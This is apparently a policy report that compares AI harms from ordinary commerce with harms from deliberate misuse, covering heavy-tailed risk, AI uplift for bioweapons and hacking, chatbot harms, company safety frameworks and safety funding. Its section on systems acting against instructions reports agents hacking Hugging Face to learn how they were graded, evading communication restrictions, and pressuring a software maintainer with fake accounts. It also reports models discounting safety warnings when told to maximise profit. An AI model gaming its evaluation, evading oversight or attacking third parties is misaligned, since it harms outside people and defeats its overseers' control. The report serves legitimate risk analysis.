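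Police, border controls and locked laboratories have stopped attackers who would otherwise have added to the record, so commerce's share is too high as a measure of the underlying danger. But regulators have also prevented commercial harm. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies elsewhere. The share therefore depends on past defences against both attackers and commercial harm. It could change quickly if a new tool helped attackers get past the defences against them while product rules still worked, or if product rules failed while the defences against attackers held.

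The tally leaves out harm that people prevented, including the skin cancer deaths that the ozone treaties averted. The harm that did happen is far smaller. The preface to the European Environment Agency's 2001 volume gives a forecast of "some thousands" of extra skin cancers over 50 years, though the models of a 10% peak imply many more. Counting averted harm would raise the totals for both commerce and states, possibly by more for states. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A nuclear war could have killed hundreds of millions of people, but nobody knows how close the false alarm came to causing one.

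Finally, slow harm is hard to trace to its cause, as the shifting estimates for lead showed. For most of the twentieth century this bias hid deaths caused by commerce. It is weaker now, and the opposite mistake is possible, because a model can attribute deaths to a product when poverty caused them. Wars also cause slow deaths, and Cirillo and Taleb note that historians include famine in the toll of some conflicts but only direct military deaths in others.

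### Heavy tails

An accurate record can also mislead if it covers too short a period to include a rare disaster. Suppose source A kills 10,000 people every year, while source B kills no one in most years but has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 100 million. On average, B kills 100,000 people a year, ten times as many as A.

The chance that B does nothing for a hundred years is 0.999 multiplied by itself a hundred times:

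0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

About nine times in ten, a perfect hundred-year record would show a million deaths from A and none from B. In the other one in ten, B would almost always have struck once and caused 99% of the deaths. Neither record would match B's true share of deaths, which is 91%. A historian would need about 700 years of records for an even chance of seeing B at all.

A century without a disaster is hardly evidence against B either. If the historian began by thinking it equally likely that B existed or did not, the century should lower the probability from 50% to only about 47%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the record rules out only annual chances above about 3%. A 3% annual chance would mean an average of 3 million deaths a year, 300 times as many as A causes.

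Statisticians call this a heavy tail: a few extreme events account for most of the total, and the average depends on events too rare to appear in most records. Terrorism and war both follow this pattern. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007 to assess how surprising the attacks of 11 September 2001 were. By their figure, the collapse of the two towers in New York killed 2,749 people, nearly six times as many as the next largest attack, a set of lorry bombs in Iraq in August 2007.

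"Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events" removed the September 11 attack on New York from its data and fitted curves to the other attacks that had killed at least ten people. One curve was a power law, in which each tenfold increase in the death toll makes attacks at least that deadly about 25 times rarer. It gave each deadly attack a 27 in a million chance of killing at least 2,749 people, as the New York attack did. With more than 13,000 deadly attacks in the data, the chance that at least one would be that large was about 30%. Curves with thinner tails gave 11% and 19%, and a looser version of the power law gave 35%. By these estimates the attack was unlikely but not extraordinary. The curves differ most at the largest death tolls, where there are too few attacks to show which curve is right.

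Clauset and Woodard then forecast the chance of another attack of that size between 2012 and 2021.

| Deadly attacks a year | Chance of at least one as large, 2012–2021 |
|---|---|
| 400 | 4–12% |
| 2,000 | 19–46% |
| 10,000 | 64–94% |

No single attack in those years killed so many people, unless one counts Islamic State's massacre of the Yazidis, a religious minority in northern Iraq, in August 2014. Demographers later estimated that it killed about 3,000 people, but the killings took place over days and in many villages. The forecast is compatible with the record whether or not the massacre counts as a single attack, so one decade can do little to test it.

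The forecast treats attacks as independent draws from a process that doesn't change. Paddock reports in *Editorial* (2013) that other statisticians questioned this assumption in discussing the paper. Clauset and Woodard accepted that it could not hold over very long periods. They also noted that their data include only attacks that happened, so the probabilities already include the effect of past prevention.

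War has a heavier tail still. Cirillo and Taleb studied 565 conflicts since the year 1 that killed more than 3,000 people each, together with mass killings by a few dictatorships. The tail was so heavy that the usual formula gave an infinite average. No war can kill more people than are alive, so they capped the curve at the world's population and recalculated the average. With deaths scaled to today's population, conflicts that killed at least 145,000 people averaged about 18 million deaths in the record and about 37 million after the correction. The historical average is about half the corrected one because the record does not include the worst war that could happen.

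Cirillo and Taleb also measured the gaps between large wars. Wars that killed at least 5 million people came 93 years apart on average, and the gaps varied enormously. If such wars arrive at random, a quiet stretch of 60 years should happen about half the time. They therefore rejected the claim, defended by Steven Pinker among others, that the decades since 1945 show a lasting decline in war, though they say the data cannot settle whether war has become rarer. Old death tolls are also very uncertain. Estimates for the eighth-century An Lushan rebellion in China run from 8 to 36 million. The heavy tail remained, though, when Cirillo and Taleb varied the figures or dropped some of the conflicts.

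Much of commerce resembles Source A, and war resembles Source B, but the match is imperfect. Tobacco's yearly toll is large and steady, but the ozone loss that governments averted would have been a rare, extreme disaster caused by commerce. A product sold worldwide can harm everyone at once, which few attackers could do. The record therefore supports the claim that commerce does most of the harm in ordinary years much better than the claim that it would do most of the harm over many centuries.

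### The reference-class problem

Even with perfect figures, we would still have to judge which past cases a new one resembles. Phosgene, for example, caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, and factories now use large amounts of it to make plastics and pesticides, as the Bhopal plant did to make MIC. Someone assessing phosgene in 1920 could reasonably have classed it with war gases, where nearly all the deaths were deliberate, or with industrial ingredients, where nearly all were by-products of trade. The two classes lead to opposite conclusions about whether to worry more about armies or factories.

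The researcher David Manheim used a much broader class in a 2026 essay on past technological revolutions. He argued that the largest ones harmed most of the people who lived through them, although later generations gained. Farming brought more food, but some ten thousand years of worse health and shorter lives. Industry brought cheap goods and about a century of crowded, polluted cities in which many children died. Manheim allowed exceptions such as vaccines, sanitation, refrigeration and bicycles, which helped people almost from the start. He suggested that technologies which change production, or give some groups power over others, tend to do harm before they do good.

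In this class, commerce and misuse can hardly be separated. Most of the harm came from changes in how people ate, worked and lived, and the same changes fed and armed larger armies. Manheim admits that his class also has a severe form of the selection problem. Farming and industry gave him the idea, so they can't also test it. For more cases, he asked ChatGPT to name the five largest transformations. When a neutral question about their early effects produced only benefits, he asked a leading one about harms. Readers of the essay objected that deaths had exceeded births in large cities since Roman times, so industry did not create that problem, and that electricity and the telephone helped their users quickly.

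Manheim wanted a base rate for AI but was not certain that technological revolutions were the right reference class, since the arrival of a new and more intelligent species might be a closer match. He thought that because there have been so few revolutions, and they differ in so many ways, people's views about what is new this time could easily outweigh any base rate.

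## Whether the pattern holds for AI

Past technologies are a guide to AI only to the extent that AI causes harm in the same ways. Several of those ways apply to AI. AI companies know more about their products than customers or regulators do, they can save money by skimping on safety, and much of the harm could fall on people who never bought anything.

But a company can change a chatbot for hundreds of millions of people overnight, so a fault can spread, and disappear, much faster than leaded petrol did. Nobel also could not see what a buyer did with his dynamite, whereas an AI company can detect a request for help with an attack and refuse it, unless it has published the model for anyone to download. And AI systems sometimes take actions that neither the seller nor the user wanted, which petrol additives and painkillers never did.

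### Bostrom's vulnerable worlds

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball, and that only much stronger policing and international government could then save civilisation. He left open whether this is true, but his four types of vulnerability clearly distinguish the routes to disaster.

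| Type | How the harm comes about | Bostrom's illustration | Nearest case in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for a few people | An atomic bomb made from glass, metal and a battery | Aum Shinrikyo, if its weapons had been easy to make |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain by using a destructive power | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation | The atomic arms race |
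| 2b | A great many actors gain from slightly harmful acts | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Leaded petrol |
| 0 | A hidden danger surprises everyone | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | CFCs before 1974 |

Type 1 is dangerous because a very small share of people would destroy a city if they could, so the risk grows with the number of people who can. In types 2a and 2b, ordinary people cause the harm, motivated by money, convenience or the fear that an enemy will strike first. Limiting access to a technology helps against type 1, but types 2a and 2b require different incentives.

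Bostrom defined devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Nothing in the record comes close, since even the highest estimate for the Second World War, 85 million deaths, was under 4% of the people then alive. The types are useful here only for the routes to catastrophe they describe.

A more destructive attack can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to carry out. Bostrom imagined five semi-skilled people working for a year. Most cities would probably survive if such groups could each make one small nuclear bomb, but one successful group would be enough to threaten civilisation if it made a disease that could kill billions.

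### The missing steps of an attack

AI would bring a type 1 world closer if it helped attackers complete the steps at which past attackers failed. Aum had money and persistence but little practical skill. Of the three, a chatbot seems most likely to provide skill.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work in biology. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five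 without it (6.6%).

The difference is well within what chance could produce, but the trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people succeeded. Specialists and forecasters had predicted that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. At the observed success rates, a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Other results slightly favoured the AI group. More of its members learned to keep cells alive (69% against 55%), and the group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, which fits Aum's trouble with hands-on skills.

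The trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attack harder. But the models it tested are well out of date. The newest, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out during the trial's last weeks, and companies have released several generations since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

Modest help can also compound over several steps. A group with a 50% chance at each of six steps succeeds about 1.6% of the time. If AI raised the chance to 70% at the skill step alone, the overall chance would be 2.2%. If AI raised it to 70% at every step except motive, the overall chance would be about 8%. The trial measured only part of the skill step, so the last figure is an illustration.

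Anthropic reported in September 2026 that researchers had attempted to use its models for biological work with possible harmful uses, and that it had disrupted every case it described, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's commentary *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026). Such a report can include only the attempts that the company noticed.

Most terrorists have killed with guns and bombs, and AI could help with those attacks too. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argued that AI companies should take conventional attacks about as seriously as chemical, biological and nuclear ones. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that the effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. Those uses would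 help with motive and organisation more than with skill.

In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, Stephen Casper and three co-authors examine which mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. They make nine predictions that events could prove wrong. Such an attack would have a commercial supplier, as the gas attacks of the First World War did. The deaths would still count as deliberate misuse, but a more careful company might have prevented them.

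### AI-assisted hacking

Hackers have no materials to buy and nothing to carry to the target, so they need far fewer steps, and AI already helps them. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that attackers have connected software designed for testing defences to cheap open models, or to other models through illegal resellers. These tools search exhaustively, learn from failed attempts and cost little to run, but they are noisy, so defenders can spot them. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and the agency said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

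Defenders use AI too. Earlier that month the agency's head, Richard Horne, said that the Linux project alone had fixed more than a thousand weaknesses in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But a fix protects only the organisations that install it.

So far AI seems to have increased the number of successful attacks more than the damage the worst attack could do. In that respect AI-assisted hacking resembles gun murder more than Aum's attempts at mass killing. That may not last. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models have solved the hardest hacking test the UK AI Security Institute has built, which contains no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability".

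### Chatbots in normal use

Several people have died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots, and their families have sued. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son. The company and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and other families. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide and that the company had weakened its safeguards to keep users engaged. OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed, among other things, his misuse of the product. This report uses "misuse" to mean using a technology to attack someone, which nobody did here, so if ChatGPT contributed to his death, the death counts as a harm from ordinary commerce.

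In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With more than 800 million weekly users, those shares came to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The company also reported that its latest model gave acceptable answers in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm, up from 77%. OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the test and held the data, much as Kehoe's laboratory did for lead.

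These figures do not show that chatbots cause suicide, since many people who talk to one about it would have been in danger anyway. About 9 in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, so if 800 million users were typical, roughly 70,000 of them would die this way each year. If chatbots raised that number by 1.5%, they would cause about 1,000 extra deaths a year, the working threshold for a catastrophe. An equal reduction would prevent about as many deaths. Either effect would be nearly impossible to see in national statistics, as the effect of lead on IQ once was.

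A company can make such harm more likely without meaning to. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse bad ideas. The company had given more weight to users' approval ratings. Some of its testers felt that something was off, but it released the update anyway because the measurements looked good. It withdrew the update within days, whereas phasing out leaded petrol took decades. OpenAI could act that quickly only because users noticed the flattery and complained, and they might not notice a slight change in how a chatbot answers someone in despair.

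### Errors in medicine, law and war

Other harms require only that someone rely on a wrong answer. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found.

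Lawyers in many countries have cited cases that a chatbot invented. The researcher Damien Charlotin has listed more than 1,000 court proceedings that involved such material. Opposing lawyers and judges look up citations, so the usual result is wasted time, and sometimes a fine.

In war there may be no such check. In 2024 the magazine +972, citing interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said the army knew the system was wrong about one person in ten. The army replied that the system was only a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the magazine was right, Lavender marked as many as 3,700 people by mistake, though the army did not attack everyone on the list. Deaths from strikes on people marked by mistake count as killing by a state, because the army meant to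 kill the people it aimed at, but it may have aimed at them because of a software error.

### Instructions to make a profit

At Bhopal and AIG, company insiders discounted warnings that conflicted with profit. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested whether AI systems do the same. In 3,600 trials, eight models acted as a financial assistant at a fictional cleaning products company. Each read a document containing an ambiguous warning and a reassurance from a company expert. In one document, workplace injuries had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, and the safety coordinator noted that the number was still below the threshold for reporting to the board.

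Some prompts added that the main objective was to maximise profit, but warned against missing real risks. With the shorter version of this instruction, the share of answers that accepted the reassurance rose by 6.8 percentage points. The share that recommended telling the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. The models mentioned the risk in their written reasoning more than 99% of the time with or without the instruction, but rated the same facts as less serious when given the instruction.

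An instruction to put safety first barely changed the answers. The paper takes this as evidence that the models were not simply following orders, though they may already have been treating safety as the priority. The effect also varied by model. Two models shifted by more than 15 points and three hardly at all, and every model reported obvious dangers. In a small follow-up, one of the most affected models resisted the instruction much better when it had more time to reason.

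The experiment had no human managers for comparison, so it can't show whether a company would be safer without the software. Even so, widespread use of one susceptible model is worrying because thousands of firms could all dismiss the same kind of warning at once, whereas human managers at different firms make different mistakes.

### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database, which its editors compile largely from news reports, is the best-known public record of harm from AI. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. Simon Mylius, who sorts the reports using a language model, found that incidents involving malicious uses such as scams and disinformation had grown about eightfold since 2022. Total incidents grew roughly fourfold, so the malicious share has about doubled.

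That trend is more trustworthy than any single figure for the share, because what gets into the database depends on what journalists notice. A fake video of a politician makes the news the same day, but a death from sepsis that software failed to predict looks like any other death from sepsis. Each entry also counts once, whether it concerns one forged photograph or a product with millions of users. The 1.2 million people a week in OpenAI's estimate hardly appear, because very few of their conversations reach a newspaper. The database therefore probably overstates the attackers' share of the harm, for much the same reason that murder gets more attention than workplace disease.

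### Systems that act against instructions

In 2026 AI systems caused harm that no customer or company had asked for. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes the best-known case. During an evaluation, hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained internet access and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. Other OpenAI agents communicated through an old wiki despite restrictions, and attacked a software repository to try to upload malicious code.

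The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a similar failure in July 2026 while testing the hacking abilities of an Anthropic model. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person unconnected with the test, it attacked just as often.

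Under the sorting rule, the Hugging Face incident counts as ordinary commerce. OpenAI built and ran the agents as part of its business and did not intend them to break into another company. The institute's test belongs with Chernobyl under state-run works because a public body ran it without seeking a profit, although a firm had built the model.

The rule concerns the aims of people, groups and states, and it is disputed whether software has aims in the same sense. This is one reason not to class the agents as the attackers, even though they needed the break-in to get what they were after, as a ransom gang needs the locked computers. Another is that blaming the agents would shift responsibility for the harm away from the company, which decided what they could access.

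The objection is stronger for prevention. An AI agent that looks for ways round barriers calls for the kind of defences used against burglars, while fines and inspections still work on the company behind it. As with fentanyl, it makes sense to keep these cases under commerce but list them separately.

Experts disagree about why the incidents happened. Many AI safety researchers blamed misalignment and expect worse as agents become more capable and learn to hide their reasoning, while many security specialists blamed companies for neglecting basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan think known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which makes it an avoidable accident like Bhopal. They doubt those methods will be enough for stronger agents without much more research, and they want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do.

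### What 272 experts expect

These incidents did little damage, so estimates of a catastrophe from AI rest mainly on judgment. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years to 2030. They did this once assuming that nobody would take new precautions, and once assuming that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective ones.

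| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new precautions | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, whoever or whatever uses them | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation (AI concentrates wealth and power) | 18% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (rivals rush out unsafe systems) | 17% | 7% |

Only the row for weapons and cyberattacks is wholly about deliberate misuse, and it includes states as well as terrorists. Competitive dynamics between companies and countries, and the concentration of power, come mostly from ordinary incentives, as in Bostrom's type 2. The experts gave attackers far more weight than they have in the peacetime record, but did not put them clearly ahead of everything else. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely: 15% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 12% to 22% for competitive dynamics.

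The study counted as catastrophic more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. Its death threshold is a thousand times this report's working threshold, but its financial threshold is only ten times as high. Losing 100 billion dollars is far easier than killing a million people, and much of the 21% may therefore reflect very expensive cyberattacks. The researchers first set the financial threshold at 10 billion dollars, but raised it because estimates already put the yearly damage from some risks above that.

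The figures are probably too high. Most of the panel studied AI risk professionally, and specialists in a danger tend to rate extreme outcomes as much likelier than forecasters with good records do. Forecasting tournaments have put the probability by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, but for disasters that kill 800 million people, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. The historical record, however, is biased toward understating the risk, because a century can easily pass without the worst event when the distribution of harm is heavy-tailed.

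With precautions, the panel's estimate of the risk from competitive dynamics fell by more than half, while its estimate for weapons and cyberattacks started higher and fell by less than half. One expert wrote that cyberattacks "will be a permanent fixture" of AI risk. The panel may have thought that rules can calm a race between companies more easily than they can eliminate attackers. But the study did not specify the precautions, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

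### Normal technology or a break with history

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay gives the best reason to expect the historical pattern to hold. They call AI a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet, whose effects can be very large but arrive slowly. American factories had access to electric power for nearly 40 years before it made them much more productive, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. If AI spreads this slowly, most of its harm will come from firms putting it to use, and society will have time to respond.

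Part of this did not hold in 2026, when agents hacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any customer was involved. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they had paid too little attention to the risks of development and testing, trusted companies too much to take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking. They still see some continuity with the past. The agents' behaviour became public while the damage was small, partly because the agents were bad at covering their tracks, and the public reacted fiercely.

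Past industries had early warnings too, as the lead industry did in 1924, and often did little about them. Kapoor and Narayanan recognise that public anger may not change how companies behave. People who expect AI to break with history also doubt that small failures will keep coming before large ones, since a more capable agent could hide what it was doing until it was too late to stop it.

The argument from slow adoption also applies better to some users than to others. Hospitals are slow to adopt AI because regulators, doctors and lawyers hold them to account for mistakes. A criminal who uses AI to search for unprotected computers faces none of those delays and can try again when it fails. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform hacking within months, not years. History is therefore probably a better guide to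 the harm AI will do through ordinary business than to the harm attackers will do with it or AI systems will do on their own.

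## Where AI threat models and safety money now go

The companies that build the most advanced AI models write threat models mainly about attackers and AI systems that escape control. These threat models barely cover ordinary commercial harm, for which history is probably the best guide. Academics, courts and consumer regulators work on such harm, but few people count that work as AI safety, and nobody seems to have added up what it costs.

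### Safety frameworks and laws

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company lists the dangerous abilities it will test its models for and the precautions it will take if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have adopted similar ones, and these company-written frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

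The table sorts the risks named in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and SB 53, a 2025 California law on the most advanced models.

| Framework or law | Attackers | AI systems out of control | Ordinary commercial harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones | Misaligned systems; automated research | None |
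| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks | AI that improves itself | None |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation | Misalignment; automated AI research | None |
| EU Code of Practice | The same three as Google DeepMind | Loss of control | No named risk, but a duty to look for others |
| SB 53 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Systems that evade control, or commit serious crimes without human oversight | None |

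Some entries fit two columns, such as Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which applies to AI that could replace or greatly speed up the best research teams. The precautions Anthropic recommends at that point guard against thieves, hostile states, the developer's own staff (including the chief executive) and the AI itself.

Anthropic deliberately leaves commercial harm out of its policy, which concerns dangers such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It leaves other harms to its usage rules and its research on AI's effects on society. But it does treat commercial competition as a cause of danger. Anthropic used to promise to keep the risk from its models acceptable whatever its rivals did, and it dropped that promise because it thinks that if careful companies paused, the least careful ones would set the pace.

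OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets out which risks the company tracks: a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Leaded petrol would have failed this test in 1925. The danger was plausible and severe, and the loss of IQ was irreversible, but no one could yet measure it. OxyContin would have failed too, because opioid addiction was not new. In 2023 OpenAI also tracked persuasion, which is no longer among its main categories. The list may change again, because OpenAI began rewriting the framework after its agents broke into Hugging Face, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

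SB 53 sets a low threshold for catastrophe but counts only sudden ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with this law and the EU Code, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The working threshold is 20 times higher for deaths and 10 times higher for losses. The Bhopal disaster would easily qualify under SB 53, but deaths from smoking would not, because they don't result from a single incident.

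The EU Code leaves companies the most room to count harm from ordinary commerce as a risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies must always assess four named risks and also identify other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives examples of these other risks, ranging from major accidents to damage to democratic processes. A company could decide that mass dependence on its chatbot was a risk to public health, but the company makes the first judgment, and the framework that OpenAI wrote to satisfy the Code covers only the four named risks.

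One of those four, harmful manipulation, could also apply to a product that keeps its own customers hooked. OpenAI defines the category as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", but the examples it gives are influence operations, election interference and similar campaigns. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and relies mainly on monitoring after release.

Newer proposals add to the middle column. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that an updated version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, adds a category for catastrophic risk from AI that trains its own successors.

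### Broader lists of risks

Government and academic lists of AI risks give commercial harm more space. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers eight topics, four of which concern malicious use: crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. The others include unreliable products, job losses, and AI's effect on people's ability to think and choose for themselves.

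Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed technical defences for only two of their four areas of risk, misuse and misalignment. They thought that ordinary safety engineering could deal with most mistakes, and that structural risks needed new norms and institutions more than technical work inside one company. Both reasons are sensible, but a company that treated the paper as a complete plan would prepare for hostile users and hostile systems without changing its own sales targets.

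The AI Risk Repository shows how much the company frameworks leave out. Slattery and colleagues attributed 42% of its risks to decisions by AI systems and 38% to decisions by people. Only three of their 24 types of harm come under malicious actors, while competition between developers, overreliance on AI and loss of decent work each have their own type. The average document they reviewed covered eight types.

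Those percentages measure how often writers mention a risk, not how likely or severe it is, so a harm that appears in fifty documents may matter less than one that appears in five. The repository's coding of intent is also a poor guide to human attackers, because the intentional risks include AI systems that pursue their own goals.

### What researchers study

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The researchers used a language model to help identify the 1,178 that dealt with safety or reliability. They also searched titles and abstracts for terms related to high-stakes uses and effects, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and false answers.

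Only 67 corporate papers on generative AI (4%) and 217 academic ones (6%) contained any of those words, after the researchers adjusted for each institution's share of the authors. Six corporate papers and 16 academic ones dealt with effects on behaviour, such as persuasion and flattery, and none of them covered addiction or people's relationships with chatbots. Even among papers on testing, a rough check by two language models suggested that only 15 to 35% dealt substantively with products already in use.

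The keywords do not clearly separate commerce from attackers. A paper on phishing counts under misinformation, although phishing is a method of fraud. A study of lonely teenagers and chatbots would count only if its summary used a word on the list. The figures are therefore a better guide to how little published research examines AI in daily use than to how research is divided between sellers and attackers.

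Strauss and colleagues wrote that the risk disclosures AI companies occasionally publish focus "almost exclusively" on malicious use and ignore profitable uses that may do as much harm. They cite four sources for this but give no count. However, Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies' filings to investors mention system failures fairly often.

Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, looked for research on two neglected harms, deskilling (the loss of abilities that people stop practising) and addiction to AI. They searched the leading AI conferences, which published about 18,000 papers in 2025. More than 2,000 of these concerned safety, and 10 concerned effects on thinking or mental health. They found only two papers on addiction and none on deskilling. Malicious actors were the third most common safety topic, with far fewer papers than false information or discrimination.

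Such harms are at least plausible. In one study that Chalkidis and Søgaard review, doctors found precancerous growths in about 28% of colonoscopies before they began using AI. After some months with AI, they found them in about 22% of the colonoscopies they did without it. Other things may have changed over those months, so AI may not explain the whole drop.

The count of 10 papers overstates the neglect, because psychologists and doctors seldom publish at machine-learning conferences. It is still a fair measure of what interests the people who build the systems.

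### Money from donors

Private donors pay for much of the AI safety work outside companies. The amounts below are estimates based on the donors' public statements.

| Donor | 2025, dollars | 2026 (expected), dollars | Main interests in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 million | 1 billion | Technical research, policy and training |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 million | 350 million | Advanced AI, and possible minds in AI systems |
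| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 million | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, effects on young people |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 million | 100 million | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 million | 30 million | Mostly AI, with some biosecurity |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 million | 20 million | Academic research on AI safety |

These six funders gave about $535 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.75 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplied three-quarters of the 2025 total and should supply more than half of the 2026 total. Its 2025 figure covers only the grants it made public. Longview's 2026 figure is twice its total for the first half of the year, and some money may be counted twice because Longview mostly advises other donors.

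None of these totals is broken down by who would cause the harm, so the best clues are the donors' stated aims. The OpenAI Foundation, Macroscopic and the Survival and Flourishing Fund all name misuse, cybersecurity or biosecurity, and together they expect to give $380 million in 2026, about a fifth of the total. Only part of that will go towards stopping attackers, and some of the biosecurity money will also help against natural epidemics. But Coefficient Giving also funds some work on attackers, so the share spent on stopping them could be more than a fifth.

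In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $29 million to groups working on AI and about $2.5 million to biosecurity. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who finances the fund, wants speed limits and off-switches for AI. He also supports liability laws and labelling rules, which are remedies for commercial harm.

Donors therefore probably spend more on misaligned systems than on attackers. They spend least on harm from products in normal use. Only the OpenAI Foundation, of the six, lists such a harm, the effect of AI on young people. Most of the foundation's wealth is a large stake in OpenAI, whose chatbot many young people use.

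### Money from governments and companies

Governments put more emphasis on malicious actors. Britain's institute for testing AI had a budget of about 66 million pounds a year by 2025, the largest of any such institute. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

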